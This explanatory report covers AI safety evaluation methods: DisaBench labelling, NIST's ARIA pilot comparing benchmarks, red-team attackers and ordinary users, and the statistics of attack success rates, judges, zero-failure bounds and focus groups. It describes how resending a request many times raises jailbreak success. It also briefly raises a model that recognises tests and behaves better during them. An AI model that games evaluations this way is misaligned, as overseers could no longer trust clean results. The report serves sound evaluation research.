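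Kim and colleagues respond that disabled people themselves disagree about pity, and that the same instructions produced much better agreement on physical harm. They report that the three models rank in the same order with or without the disputed answers. In future versions, they want more than one person to settle disputes, and they want to separate outputs that no model should produce from those whose acceptability depends on a community's norms. To protect the annotators' privacy, they don't plan to release the individual labels, so outsiders won't be able to study who disagreed about what.

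Samiksha's researchers avoided one source of false agreement by not writing model answers. The Collective Intelligence Project gives the example of a woman who writes, mostly in Hindi, that she wants to be safe from her violent husband without sending him to jail. A reply in English that cites the relevant law is technically correct but ignores her dilemma. One better reply offers a confidential helpline, and another explains a court order that doesn't involve jail. If either were used as the model answer, a program comparing replies with it could mark the other as wrong.

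The raters' spoken explanations also preserve reasons that an average score would leave out. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) similarly recommends pairing every aggregate score with at least one evaluation in which affected people decide what counts as evidence and success. This could be a close study of a few people chosen for their differences.

### Items that age or leak

Some labels hold only for a particular time and place. Eighteen of DisaBench's prompts contain disputed terms for disability. Kim and colleagues note that "handicapped" is offensive in English, while the French government uses the equivalent word. They want anyone who uses such prompts to document the language and period each prompt applies to, and to work with local communities on versions in other languages instead of translating the labels. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of tests in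 Icelandic, similarly warns against unchecked machine translation and calls for native speakers to write and vet the items.

The Icelandic study also recommends checking whether test items have leaked into training data. Kim and colleagues plan to publish their prompts, which would let others rerun them but also let developers train models on them. A model could then learn a safe answer to the egg question and still give a blind user dangerous advice about deep frying.

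Kim and colleagues describe DisaBench as a method that others can extend, so a community could write new prompts when the old ones leak or go out of date. New questions can be cheap. Samiksha paid writers 10 rupees for each one, or 8,100 rupees (under $100) for all 810, not counting training and supervision. To keep old and new scores comparable, an evaluator would have to run both sets of prompts on some of the same models. Keeping the new prompts secret would protect them for longer, but then disabled people outside the project couldn't check whether the wording and labels were still right.

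## One pilot that tested the same applications three ways

Evaluators rarely test the same system with a benchmark, a red team and ordinary users, so when the results differ, the cause could be the system or the method. In autumn 2024 NIST used all three on the same chatbots in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to NIST's pilot report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, November 2025). Each was a text chatbot for at least one of three tasks: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips.

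NIST chose harmless tasks because it didn't want to test with real private data or dangerous material. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that each task stands in for a more serious risk with a similar structure. For example, a chatbot that must avoid revealing how a TV series ends has to withhold some information while still being useful.

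| Scenario | Risk it stands for | What the application must not do | Fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV spoilers | Disclosure of private or dangerous information | Reveal plot details that the user wants to avoid | 3 |
| Meal planner | Worse performance for some groups of users | Suggest food that conflicts with the user's requirements | 8 |
| Pathfinder (travel) | Confident false statements | State false travel information confidently | 5 |

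An application could also break a guardrail by withholding something it was allowed to say. For example, a TV chatbot would fail if it refused to discuss a show's theme song, just as it would if it gave away the ending.

### The attackers and the ordinary users

Humane Intelligence recruited attackers through an online public exercise in September and October 2024, the qualifying round for its Arlington event. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled in the exercise, which was open to anyone aged 18 or over who lived in the United States. The organisers specifically invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers and security specialists.

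The instructions told attackers to "break" the guardrails and gave examples of success, such as getting the travel planner to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. The instructions also explained which real risk each scenario stood for.

NIST planned to recruit volunteers from the federal government as the ordinary users, whom it calls field testers. They began with a session on any topic they liked. They then chose their own series, meal or trip and talked to the chatbot until they had the information they needed. The common interface hid from both groups which application they were using.

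NIST eventually wants hundreds of attackers and thousands of ordinary users, but the pilot was much smaller. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which describes the scoring method, uses the opinions of 51 attackers and 19 ordinary users. It uses so few of the 457 attackers who enrolled perhaps partly because the published scores cover only three of the seven applications.

### Eight questions about hamburgers

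The appendices to the pilot report, NIST (2025), list every fixed prompt. All eight for the meal planner ask about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, or follow up on such a request. Some ask for versions to suit a vegetarian, someone with coeliac disease, someone with nut allergies, a party of eight or a $50 budget. Another asks for the food "the more raw, the better", which invites unsafe advice.

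Some of these prompts are written as replies, but a script sends them regardless of what the planner has just answered. One begins "Ok, thanks". Another expresses surprise that the ingredients don't include cheese, which makes little sense if they do, or if the planner receives the question on its own. A low score on such a prompt could be due to the wording of the prompt or to the planner.

The test was also less automated than most benchmarks. One engineer typically ran the scripts, but people graded the replies, using the same procedure as for the other two tests. This costs more than automated scoring, but it makes differences between the tests less likely to result from a change of judge.

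### Seven annotators and 508 dialogues

Seven trained annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 dialogues. Of these, 964 concerned risk, an average of nearly two per dialogue. The others concerned how useful the dialogue was (391), the chatbot's style (100), the quality of its content (65) and the course of the conversation (62).

Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) set out the procedure in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*. Annotators had to pass a test before they started, and NIST gave them reference material because they needed to know a plot to identify spoilers. NIST didn't tell them which test a dialogue came from, although the design document states that attacks are easy to recognise. The procedure called for annotators to grade all 508 dialogues for usefulness, but there are only 391 annotations in that category, so some dialogues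 must have gone ungraded.

On whether the application had broken a guardrail, the annotators' answers were as follows:

| Answer | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| Question not reached | 223 | – |

Annotators were not asked the question if they had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to the one it depended on. When they were asked, they couldn't decide in 15% of cases (111 of 741), even with the reference material. During calibration, a formal review, annotators discussed their discrepancies and tried to agree. If they couldn't, the procedure was to keep their separate answers instead of taking a majority vote.

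The share of definite answers that were "yes" fell from 29% before calibration to 18% afterwards. Discussion may have persuaded annotators that some supposed violations were harmless, but the number of definite answers also fell, from 630 to 267, so the calibrated dialogues may have contained fewer violations. Neither percentage estimates how often guardrails fail in ordinary use, because the counts include the attacks.

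### From answers to a risk score

NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires in what it calls the Contextual Robustness Index. The index is a tree, with individual answers at the bottom and one overall score at the top. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Combine the answers to each question.
2. Combine the questions into one score from the annotators and one from the testers themselves.
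3. Average those two scores to get a result for each test.
4. Take the highest of the three test results as the overall score.

For the attacks on the travel planner, the annotators' score was 3.52 and the attackers' own score was 2.24, for an average of 2.88. The fixed prompts have only an annotators' score because they involved no human tester.

NIST's example results cover one application per scenario. The last column, which is not from NIST, shows the average of the three tests for comparison.

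| Application | Fixed prompts | Attackers | Ordinary users | Overall (highest) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| TV | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| Meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

Greenberg and colleagues state the rule of taking the highest score, which had already appeared in an example in the design document. The rule suits safety testing because a good result in one test can't offset a bad result in another. With averaging, the meal planner's overall score would be 4.16, despite its 6.30 on the fixed prompts.

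The rule also has drawbacks. The overall score comes from a different test for each application: attackers for travel, ordinary users for TV and fixed prompts for meals. If the meal planner's developer fixed every weakness that the attackers found, the overall score would still be 6.30. That score is based on eight prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores behind it come from small samples. When each result contains random error, the highest of three also tends to be one that the error has raised.

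A less visible choice had just as much effect on the TV chatbot's score. NIST took the median, or middle value, of ordinary users' questionnaire scores, though it mostly used means elsewhere. The five scores were 5.00 each for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for revealing spoilers. Their median is 5.00 and their mean is 3.33. With the mean, the result for ordinary users would have been about 3.46 instead of 4.29, and the overall score would have been 3.55, the result for attackers.

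Much of the TV chatbot's overall risk score therefore comes from users who found it only moderately useful. Users rated helpfulness on a seven-point scale, and the published figures are consistent with a simple conversion in which the midpoint becomes 5.00. If that conversion is right, the typical user strongly disagreed that the chatbot had revealed a spoiler. NIST calls the overall number a score for "validity and reliability", which covers usefulness, but a reader who knows that the scenario concerns spoilers could easily misinterpret it.

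### Comparing the tests on the same questions

The three test results aren't based on quite the same kinds of data. Apart from the missing opinions for the fixed prompts, annotators answered extra questions about the human conversations, such as whether the chatbot gave low-value information. The scores for that question look odd because they are 4.69 for all three applications in the attackers' conversations, and 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in the ordinary users'. Three chatbots with different tasks are unlikely to match so closely, so NIST may have pooled the answers. The procedure also had annotators assess content only in dialogues where a guardrail was broken, which aren't typical.

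Five questions appear in all three tests. They ask whether the application worked as claimed, whether its answer reflected the request, whether it broke a guardrail, whether its information was out of date and whether the user seemed dissatisfied. Averaging NIST's scores for just those five gives a fairer comparison:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Attackers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
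| TV | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meals | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

Every application now behaves worse with attackers than with ordinary users, as one would expect, since attackers are trying to cause failures. In NIST's own results, the TV chatbot was the only exception. The difference is modest, between 0.6 and 0.9 points.

The fixed prompts were much less consistent, making the travel and TV applications look better than either group of people did and the meal planner look far worse. A developer who ran only the fixed prompts would have missed most of the travel planner's problems. The meal planner's developer might have spent weeks fixing faults that ordinary users rarely encountered.

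Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's results: users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may handle single scripted messages badly, or the prompts may not resemble real requests. The comparison above counts against the first as the main explanation. Annotators also graded the ordinary users' conversations, which scored 2.84 on the same five questions, compared with 6.30 for the fixed prompts. Users' failure to notice problems can't explain that gap, because both scores came from annotators. The remaining explanations are the model's handling of scripted messages, the choice of prompts, or chance.

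### Annotators' labels and users' opinions

NIST planned to compare what happened in a conversation with what the user thought had happened. In the *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) call the difference for TV spoilers the "exposure-perception gap". This gap matters because people can protect themselves from an error only if they notice it.

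The combined scores from annotators and testers were:

| Application | Attacks, annotators | Attacks, attackers | Ordinary use, annotators | Ordinary use, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 3.52 | 2.24 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| TV | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meals | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

Annotators gave the worse score in five of the six comparisons. The two groups answered different questions, so this difference alone doesn't show that users overlook risks. The users' scores come mostly from questions about whether the information was helpful, accurate, complete and satisfying, while the annotators also considered guardrails and whether the information was current.

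Annotators' and users' scores match most closely on guardrails in ordinary use. Annotators' scores for violations were 3.42 for travel, 3.26 for TV and 2.50 for meals. Users' scores for the corresponding statement, for example that the planner had suggested food that conflicted with their requirements, were 3.33, 0 and 3.33 respectively. For TV, annotators found some violations although the typical user reported none. This is plausible, since people who haven't watched a series may not realise that a chatbot has given away its ending.

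For travel and meals, the users' and annotators' scores look similar but have different meanings. Users chose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and their score of 3.33 is what "disagree" becomes on a scale from 0 to 10. The typical user therefore disagreed that there was a problem, but that answer still added a third of the maximum risk. The annotators answered yes, no or unable to determine. Measuring the gap properly would require counting the conversations in which both the annotators and the user reported a violation, only the annotators did, or only the user did.

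The attackers' opinions pose a similar problem. Their combined score averages only two items: the number of attacks they thought had succeeded and how irrelevant the answers were. An attacker who succeeded once in ten tries may report a low success rate, while an annotator who reads the whole dialogue correctly marks the guardrail as broken.

### What the scores can't support

NIST warns that comparisons between the three applications "are not meaningful" because each has a different task. The meal planner's score of 6.30 therefore doesn't show that it is more dangerous than the travel planner, which scored 2.88. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty, so ranking even two applications with the same task would require more evidence.

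The pilot covered seven applications in three scenarios, so at least one scenario must have had three or more applications. NIST could have shown their results side by side, but Greenberg and colleagues chose examples from three separate tasks to keep readers from ranking models based on a pilot. That was a reasonable precaution with 19 ordinary users, but it means the example results don't directly compare competing products.

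Their theory includes a cautious way to make such a comparison. One application ranks as no riskier than another only if their trees have the same structure and calculation rules, and its score is equal or lower at every point. If one meal planner does better with attackers and the other with ordinary users, neither ranks above the other. This avoids hiding a trade-off in an overall score, but with dozens of points in each tree, many pairs of applications would have no ranking.

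The harmless tasks further limit what the pilot can show. Developers train models to withhold dangerous information, but rarely to withhold spoilers for *Friends*, the subject of the TV prompts. A model could therefore reveal spoilers but refuse to help with a weapon, or do the opposite. The meal planner is meant to represent unequal performance across groups of users, but its fixed prompts vary the diet and budget, not the customer's background or language. NIST says it will test how well each scenario represents its risk as the programme continues. Until then, the results are best read as evidence only about how the applications handle TV spoilers, meal planning and travel.

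Other organisations can now plan a larger version of the pilot. NIST's publications page lists an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, dated 18 September 2026, which sets out the components of this kind of evaluation. A supermarket choosing between two planners could test both with the same prompts, attackers and customers, which would avoid the problem of different tasks.

### Questionnaires instead of focus groups

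The pilot included no focus groups, although the design document lists them among the sources of qualitative evidence. NIST learned what testers thought from questionnaires they completed after each scenario.

The ordinary users' form had 13 items. Two asked how likely users were to cook the meal, watch the series or take the trip, and how likely they were to use the application again, with space to explain each answer. The attackers' form had 12 items, including some that asked them to describe their strategy and any harmful outputs outside the scenario. The risk scores use only five of the users' items, two of the attackers' items and none of the written explanations.

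For some purposes a questionnaire is better than a group discussion, because everyone answers the same questions and no confident speaker can influence the others. The evaluator can also compare each answer with the saved conversation. If the woman on fixed doses of insulin had tested a planner, she could have ticked "very unlikely" when asked how likely she was to cook the meal, and explained why.

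But she would have had to spot the problem alone, and nobody would have asked her what a safer menu looked like. The form had a question about whether the food conflicted with users' "dietary restrictions or preferences", which doesn't obviously cover a menu of safe ingredients with the wrong timing. In a group, another participant might have raised the timing, as one in the LaMDA sessions raised wheelchair basketball. NIST also planned to recruit its ordinary users from government volunteers, not for a shared condition or experience, so a group of 19 might include nobody who could recognise the danger in that menu.

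The TV chatbot's scores show where a discussion would have helped most. Its typical user rated it halfway between incomplete and complete, so the developer can't tell from the rating what to add. A moderator could have brought several of those users together, given them their saved conversations, and asked what was missing.

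## When findings can be compared with benchmark scores

In NIST's pilot, one meal planner scored very differently when tested with fixed prompts, by attackers and by ordinary users, although the same annotators graded all three tests. These scores contradict one another only if they have the same estimand, which is the statistical term for the quantity a reported number is meant to estimate. For example, a pollster may report the share of 1,000 surveyed voters who support a candidate, but the estimand is the share of all voters who do.

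An attack success rate also has an estimand, the specific quantity it is meant to estimate, though few red teams write it down. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to compare two such rates. They give an analogy from medical trials, in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after two years and 40% of patients on the old one are alive after three. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part, because they measure survival over different periods. The researchers show that well-known comparisons of attacks on AI systems contain the same kind of mistake.

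### What a success rate estimates

An evaluator has to settle four things to define the estimand of an attack success rate:

- the success criterion, which is the exact kind of output that counts as a failure of the system
- the goals, meaning which forbidden requests the attackers pursue and how much weight each gets
- the conditions, such as what the attackers know about the system and which resources they have
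- the rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison of two rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the estimands be worth comparing as evidence for the claim in question. Measurement validity requires that each rate be a valid measurement of its own estimand. An estimand can be precisely defined and still be irrelevant to the claim. For example, an evaluator could define a failure as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

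The same reasoning applies to benchmarks. The supermarket's allergen benchmark had a failure rate of 4%, and its external tester succeeded in one conversation out of 30, or 3.3%. The two figures look close, but they differ in every respect that matters:

| | Allergen benchmark | External tester |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A forbidden ingredient in the plan | A day's menu below the minimum energy intake |
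| Requests | 500 that name an allergen | Arguments for a starvation diet |
| Attempts | One reply per request | 30 long conversations, all with the same goal |
| What the rate estimates | How often such requests fail on the first reply | How often this tester succeeds, if she works the same way again |

A comparison can be unfair even when the procedure is identical. If a developer trains a new version of an AI system on the benchmark's questions, the new version's score no longer measures what the old version's score did. A fair comparison can also use different procedures. To compare toxic replies in English and French, an evaluator needs one definition of toxicity but different prompts and rater instructions for each language.

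Scores for different risks within one benchmark can be just as hard to compare. If a model fails 40% of the items on adult content and 20% of those on hate speech, the hate speech items may simply be easier to pass. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The two rates can be meaningfully compared if the evaluator draws both sets of requests from real use, because they then measure how often the system complies with each kind of request that people make.

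### One try or 392

Suppose a system complies with a forbidden request 1% of the time. An evaluator who sends the request once has a 1% chance of recording a success. If she sends it 392 times and counts the goal as achieved when any reply complies, and the replies are independent, the probability is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

The system, the request and the judge are the same in both cases.

In a published comparison of two attack methods, the researchers collected 392 replies per request for their own method, eight under each of 49 settings, but only one for the rival method. They reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for the rival, and concluded that theirs was more effective. It may be, but the two rates estimate different quantities. A program picked the most promising of the 392 replies for the judge, so the method didn't quite get 392 chances. When Chouldechova and colleagues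 repeated the experiment, that step lowered the success rate only modestly.

They also tested what repetition alone achieves. They took 160 requests from another study, sent each one unaltered to a version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, and collected 50 replies to each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 more elaborate methods had reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies didn't use identical judges, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but most of the other methods had scored below 60%.

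An evaluator can't convert a single-try rate into a many-try rate without more data. Two systems can each comply with 20% of requests on average, yet differ after repeated tries. Suppose system A always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the rest, while system B complies with each request 20% of the time. After ten tries at every request, A would still have complied with only 20% of them, but B would have complied at least once with about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in Llama 2. Settings that made replies more random left the single-try rate at about 20% over most of the range, but raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

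The single-try rate is closer to what a customer who asks once would experience, while the many-try rate is closer to what a patient attacker can achieve. Most benchmarks test each item only once, so a red team that allows retries will usually report more failures on the same requests, even if its testers add no skill.

Reports don't always make clear what unit a rate is based on. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2. Anthropic reported harmful responses in four of 328 cases, or 1.2%, where each case was a prompt with five sampled replies. Users receive replies, so a reader might want the share of the 1,640 replies that was harmful, but Anthropic didn't publish that count. Once an exercise is over, nobody can recalculate the rate without records of individual replies.

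### When the judge's mistakes favour one system

Even if two estimands match, the judge can spoil the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect in a formula for single tries:

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Here α is the true probability that an attack succeeds. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. E(ASR) is the expected attack success rate, the average that evaluators would report if they repeated the exercise many times.

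In their example, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The expected rate for system A is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. The judge misses more of A's failures and raises more false alarms about B, so B looks considerably less safe. More attacks wouldn't help, because they would only bring the reported rates closer to 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. High agreement between two raters wouldn't rule out the problem.

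An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates for each system can rearrange the formula:

α = (E(ASR) − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for both systems. To estimate the error rates, she needs people to label a sample of each system's replies and has to trust their labels. The correction is also less reliable when failures are rare. If a system fails once in 1,000 attacks and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the expected measured rate is about 2.1%, and roughly 96% of the counted successes are false alarms. A small error in the estimated FPR would then obscure the true rate.

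Judges do treat real systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, the choice of judge determined which of two other models looked safer. A rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%.

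Sometimes the requests are flawed. In the study with the 160 requests, attacks in the "political activities" category succeeded over 80% of the time against two OpenAI models, which suggested that the models routinely broke OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten requests with the policy that was probably in force. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Several only asked whether the model could do something, so a model could "fail" by answering yes.

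### Why more testers report more flaws

Many red teams report how many flaws they found instead of a rate, and this count depends on how many people looked. If each tester independently has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, the probability that at least one of k testers finds it is 1 − 0.95^k. This probability is 40% for ten testers and 92% for fifty.

Suppose a system has 20 such flaws. Ten testers would find about eight of them on average, and fifty would find about 18. A reader who saw only the two totals might think the second team had tested a much worse system. By contrast, expanding a benchmark from 500 items to 5,000 of the same kind makes the score more precise but does not tend to raise or lower it.

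The calculation assumes that testers work independently, but they often don't. People with the same training and instructions tend to look in the same places. In the extreme case, where fifty testers all follow one script and get the same replies, their combined chance of finding the flaw is still 5%. A team of ten people with different languages and professions could find more than those fifty.

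Software testers can estimate how much remains undiscovered when a program generates the test inputs at random. *STADS* (2018) borrows the method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see from how many they have seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next input reveals something new is

U = f₁ / n

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of flaws that exactly one input has revealed. If 1,000 random inputs reveal 12 flaws, three of them only once, the estimate is 0.3%, and the testers can expect to need about 333 more inputs to find the next new flaw. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses this probability to assess the residual risk after testing ends.

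The estimate covers only the inputs that the program might generate and the flaws that it can detect. If the program writes random requests in English, the estimate doesn't cover requests in Hindi, and a checker that reads ingredient lists can't detect that lunch is too late. Human red teamers violate the method's main assumption because they abandon dull areas and return to promising ones. If ten testers found the same flaw, it may be common, or they may just have tried the same obvious thing.

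### What zero failures can show

If an evaluator sees no failures in n trials, the true failure rate may still be above zero. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If each trial fails with probability p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

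(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If none of 500 randomly chosen conversations contains a starvation menu, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6%, or one in 167. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the supermarket would need 30,000 conversations without a failure. Kaur does the same calculation for AdvBench, the collection of 520 harmful requests, and finds that a model that fails none of them could still fail 0.57% of such requests, or one in 174.

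O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook extract, points out that the trials must be independent and have the same probability of failure. Benchmark prompts are often not independent, because their writers produce many variations on one template. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, each prompt counts as only 0.29 of an independent one. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the limit would rise to roughly 2%.

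Testers who choose where to look break both requirements. They change their approach after each failure, so each attempt depends on the last and the probability of success keeps changing. Their attempts also aren't a sample of customers' conversations. If starvation menus appear only when customers mention religious fasting, testers who never think of fasting could make 300,000 attempts without finding one. The rule would then give a limit of one in 100,000, even if the menus were common during Ramadan. The limit can also be too high. If the testers knew the planner's weak points and attacked them for a week without success, their failed attempts would be better evidence of safety than the same number of random conversations.

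Kaur proposes counting a whole campaign as one trial, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one experiment. To judge how strongly a clean result suggests that a system is acceptable, the evaluator needs to know how often such campaigns succeed against unsafe systems and how often they succeed against acceptable ones. If these rates are 90% and 10%, a clean result is nine times as likely with an acceptable system (0.9/0.1). If they are 90% and 85%, it is only 1.5 times as likely (0.15/0.10). A high success rate against unsafe systems is therefore not enough to make a red team's clean result informative.

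The supermarket could estimate the first probability with a positive control, by giving its testers an old planner with a known fault and checking how many campaigns find it. Kaur says developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how their red teams did against them. The second probability is harder to estimate because someone first has to establish that a system is acceptable. If a model recognises tests and behaves better during them, a clean result would also be less informative than the control result would imply.

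Kaur also compares a clean benchmark run with a single failure as evidence of whether a system's failure rate is an unacceptable 0.1% or an acceptable 0.05%. With 520 independent prompts, one failure is 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate, and a clean run is 1.3 times as likely at the lower one, so the failure is the stronger evidence, though both are weak. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean run is stronger, which Kaur presents as a point in favour of benchmarks. But a single failure in 520 prompts then also favours the lower rate, because a system with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. One reproduced failure is close to conclusive evidence that the system can produce the harmful output, while a clean run is almost no evidence that it can't.

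The rule of three is also a poor way to rank systems. If one planner has no failures in 300 random conversations and another has none in 3,000, their upper limits are 1% and 0.1%, but the limits differ only because the supermarket tested the second planner more. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision-makers who use the rule to compare options can make incoherent assessments.

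### Why counting themes doesn't show how common a harm is

If seven of ten focus groups complain that a meal planner ignores their insulin doses and two complain about rude wording, the first problem isn't necessarily 3.5 times as common as the second.

Even under ideal conditions, the number of groups in which a problem comes up isn't proportional to the number of people it affects. If a researcher recruits customers at random into groups of eight, and everyone who has had a problem mentions it, a problem that affects 5% of customers will come up in 34% of groups (1 − 0.95^8), and one that affects 25% will come up in 90%. The second problem is five times as common but comes up in only 2.7 times as many groups. With three people per group, as in most of the LaMDA sessions, the 5% problem would come up in 14% of groups.

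Real groups don't meet these conditions, because researchers rarely recruit at random and participants influence one another. Groups can also suppress a complaint. Kitzinger (1995), in *Qualitative Research*, describes residents of a care home who kept interrupting anyone who criticised the staff, saying "you can't complain". A count of groups that criticised the staff would have been too low, and the interruptions showed that some residents feared punishment. In other research she cites, groups were angrier than people interviewed alone, so the bias can go in either direction.

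Kitzinger advises against using percentages in focus-group reports and recommends questionnaires for finding out how many people hold an opinion. *Healthcare workers' attitudes to working during pandemic influenza*, a focus-group study, similarly judged the significance of a view by how participants raised and discussed it rather than how often. Some researchers do count themes. *On quantitizing revisited* describes an imaginary study in which 85 of 100 new mothers mention lack of sleep, a percentage with a clear meaning because each mother answers alone. The article also applies statistics to 80 imaginary students in ten focus groups, but the meaning of a percentage there would be less clear because the students have heard one another.

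The share of people who object to an output also differs from the share of outputs that are harmful. Five of the eight people in the supermarket's group found the remark about "proper healthy food" insulting, but they had all read the same saved answer, so their reactions don't show how often the planner writes such things. To find out, the supermarket could write a definition of the theme and have people with diabetes use it to label a random sample of the planner's answers. Unlike the number of groups, the resulting rate would have a clear estimand, the share of all the planner's answers that fit the definition.

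### The dispute over turning findings into numbers

Some red teamers would not turn many of their findings into measurements. Chouldechova and colleagues, who study measurement, accept that some red teaming can't or shouldn't produce measurements, and that some was never meant to. Red teams often try to prove that a failure is possible or to find one that nobody expected. Evaluators can't count a kind of harm until somebody has defined it. Microsoft's red team argues in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that benchmarks measure existing ideas of harm, while its own work helps define new ones. Majumdar and colleagues similarly describe red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking about whether a proposed solution is suitable at all. If managers judged such work by its success rate, testers would have reason to repeat what already succeeds.

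A developer with 139 failures and six engineers still has to decide what to repair first, and vivid failures may get more attention than common ones. Refusing to count can also hide weak work, since outsiders can't tell a team that found little after a serious search from one that barely tried. Both problems are reasons to record effort, severity and repeat trials for each finding, but neither requires a success rate for the whole exercise.

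Other researchers think better measurement can make much more of this work comparable. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that AI evaluators have to measure abstract and disputed concepts, a problem social scientists have worked on for over fifty years with concepts such as democracy. They separate four levels: the broad concept, an explicit definition, the instruments (such as instructions for raters) and the measurements. For example, an evaluator might define demeaning text by particular patterns, such as comparing a social group to animals or to a disease, and then train people to count them.

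Separating the four levels lets people without technical training join the argument about definitions. Before anyone writes a scoring program, people with diabetes can say whether a "safe menu" must fit their insulin doses. If two red teams disagree, the levels also help show whether they defined harm differently or only measured it differently. Wallach and colleagues would then check the measurements in several ways, such as whether they look reasonable to the people affected, and repeat those checks whenever somebody used the instrument in a new setting.

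Critics can object that a definition doesn't remove a disagreement about values. DisaBench's annotators had a definition of pity but still hardly agreed on what counted as pity. An evaluator could report results under two definitions to show how the disagreement affects them, but two systems might rank differently under each. The method also can't measure the rate of harms that nobody has noticed yet, so it works best in a second exercise, after an exploratory one has found something worth defining.

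People who must approve or reject a system often want a single scale, and safety engineering offers one. Engineers describe risk by the severity and likelihood of harm, and safety standards set target probabilities for dangerous failures. Yu and colleagues want AI benchmarks to adopt this approach. The best argument for it is that decision-makers already compare unlike things. An official who approves a planner with a 96% score and a known starvation fault has decided that the fault matters less than the benefits. If she has to write down how much weight she gave each, other people can challenge her decision.

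Kaur shows how a regulator's stated preference between two errors can determine how many tests a system must pass. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the system equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "acceptable" means half that, the regulator needs to see 915 independent prompts without a failure. If the unsafe rate is 0.01%, the number rises to 92,097.

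The likelihood and severity scores needed to calculate risk are rarely available. A red team's finding comes without a likelihood, and if someone guesses one, the resulting risk score is also a guess. Severity scores are unreliable too. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Multiplying likelihood by severity can also hide a moral judgement, because no test can show how many times worse one harm is than another. If an insult counts as 1 and a hospital admission as 1,000, an insult in every thousandth conversation gets the same risk score as an admission in every millionth.

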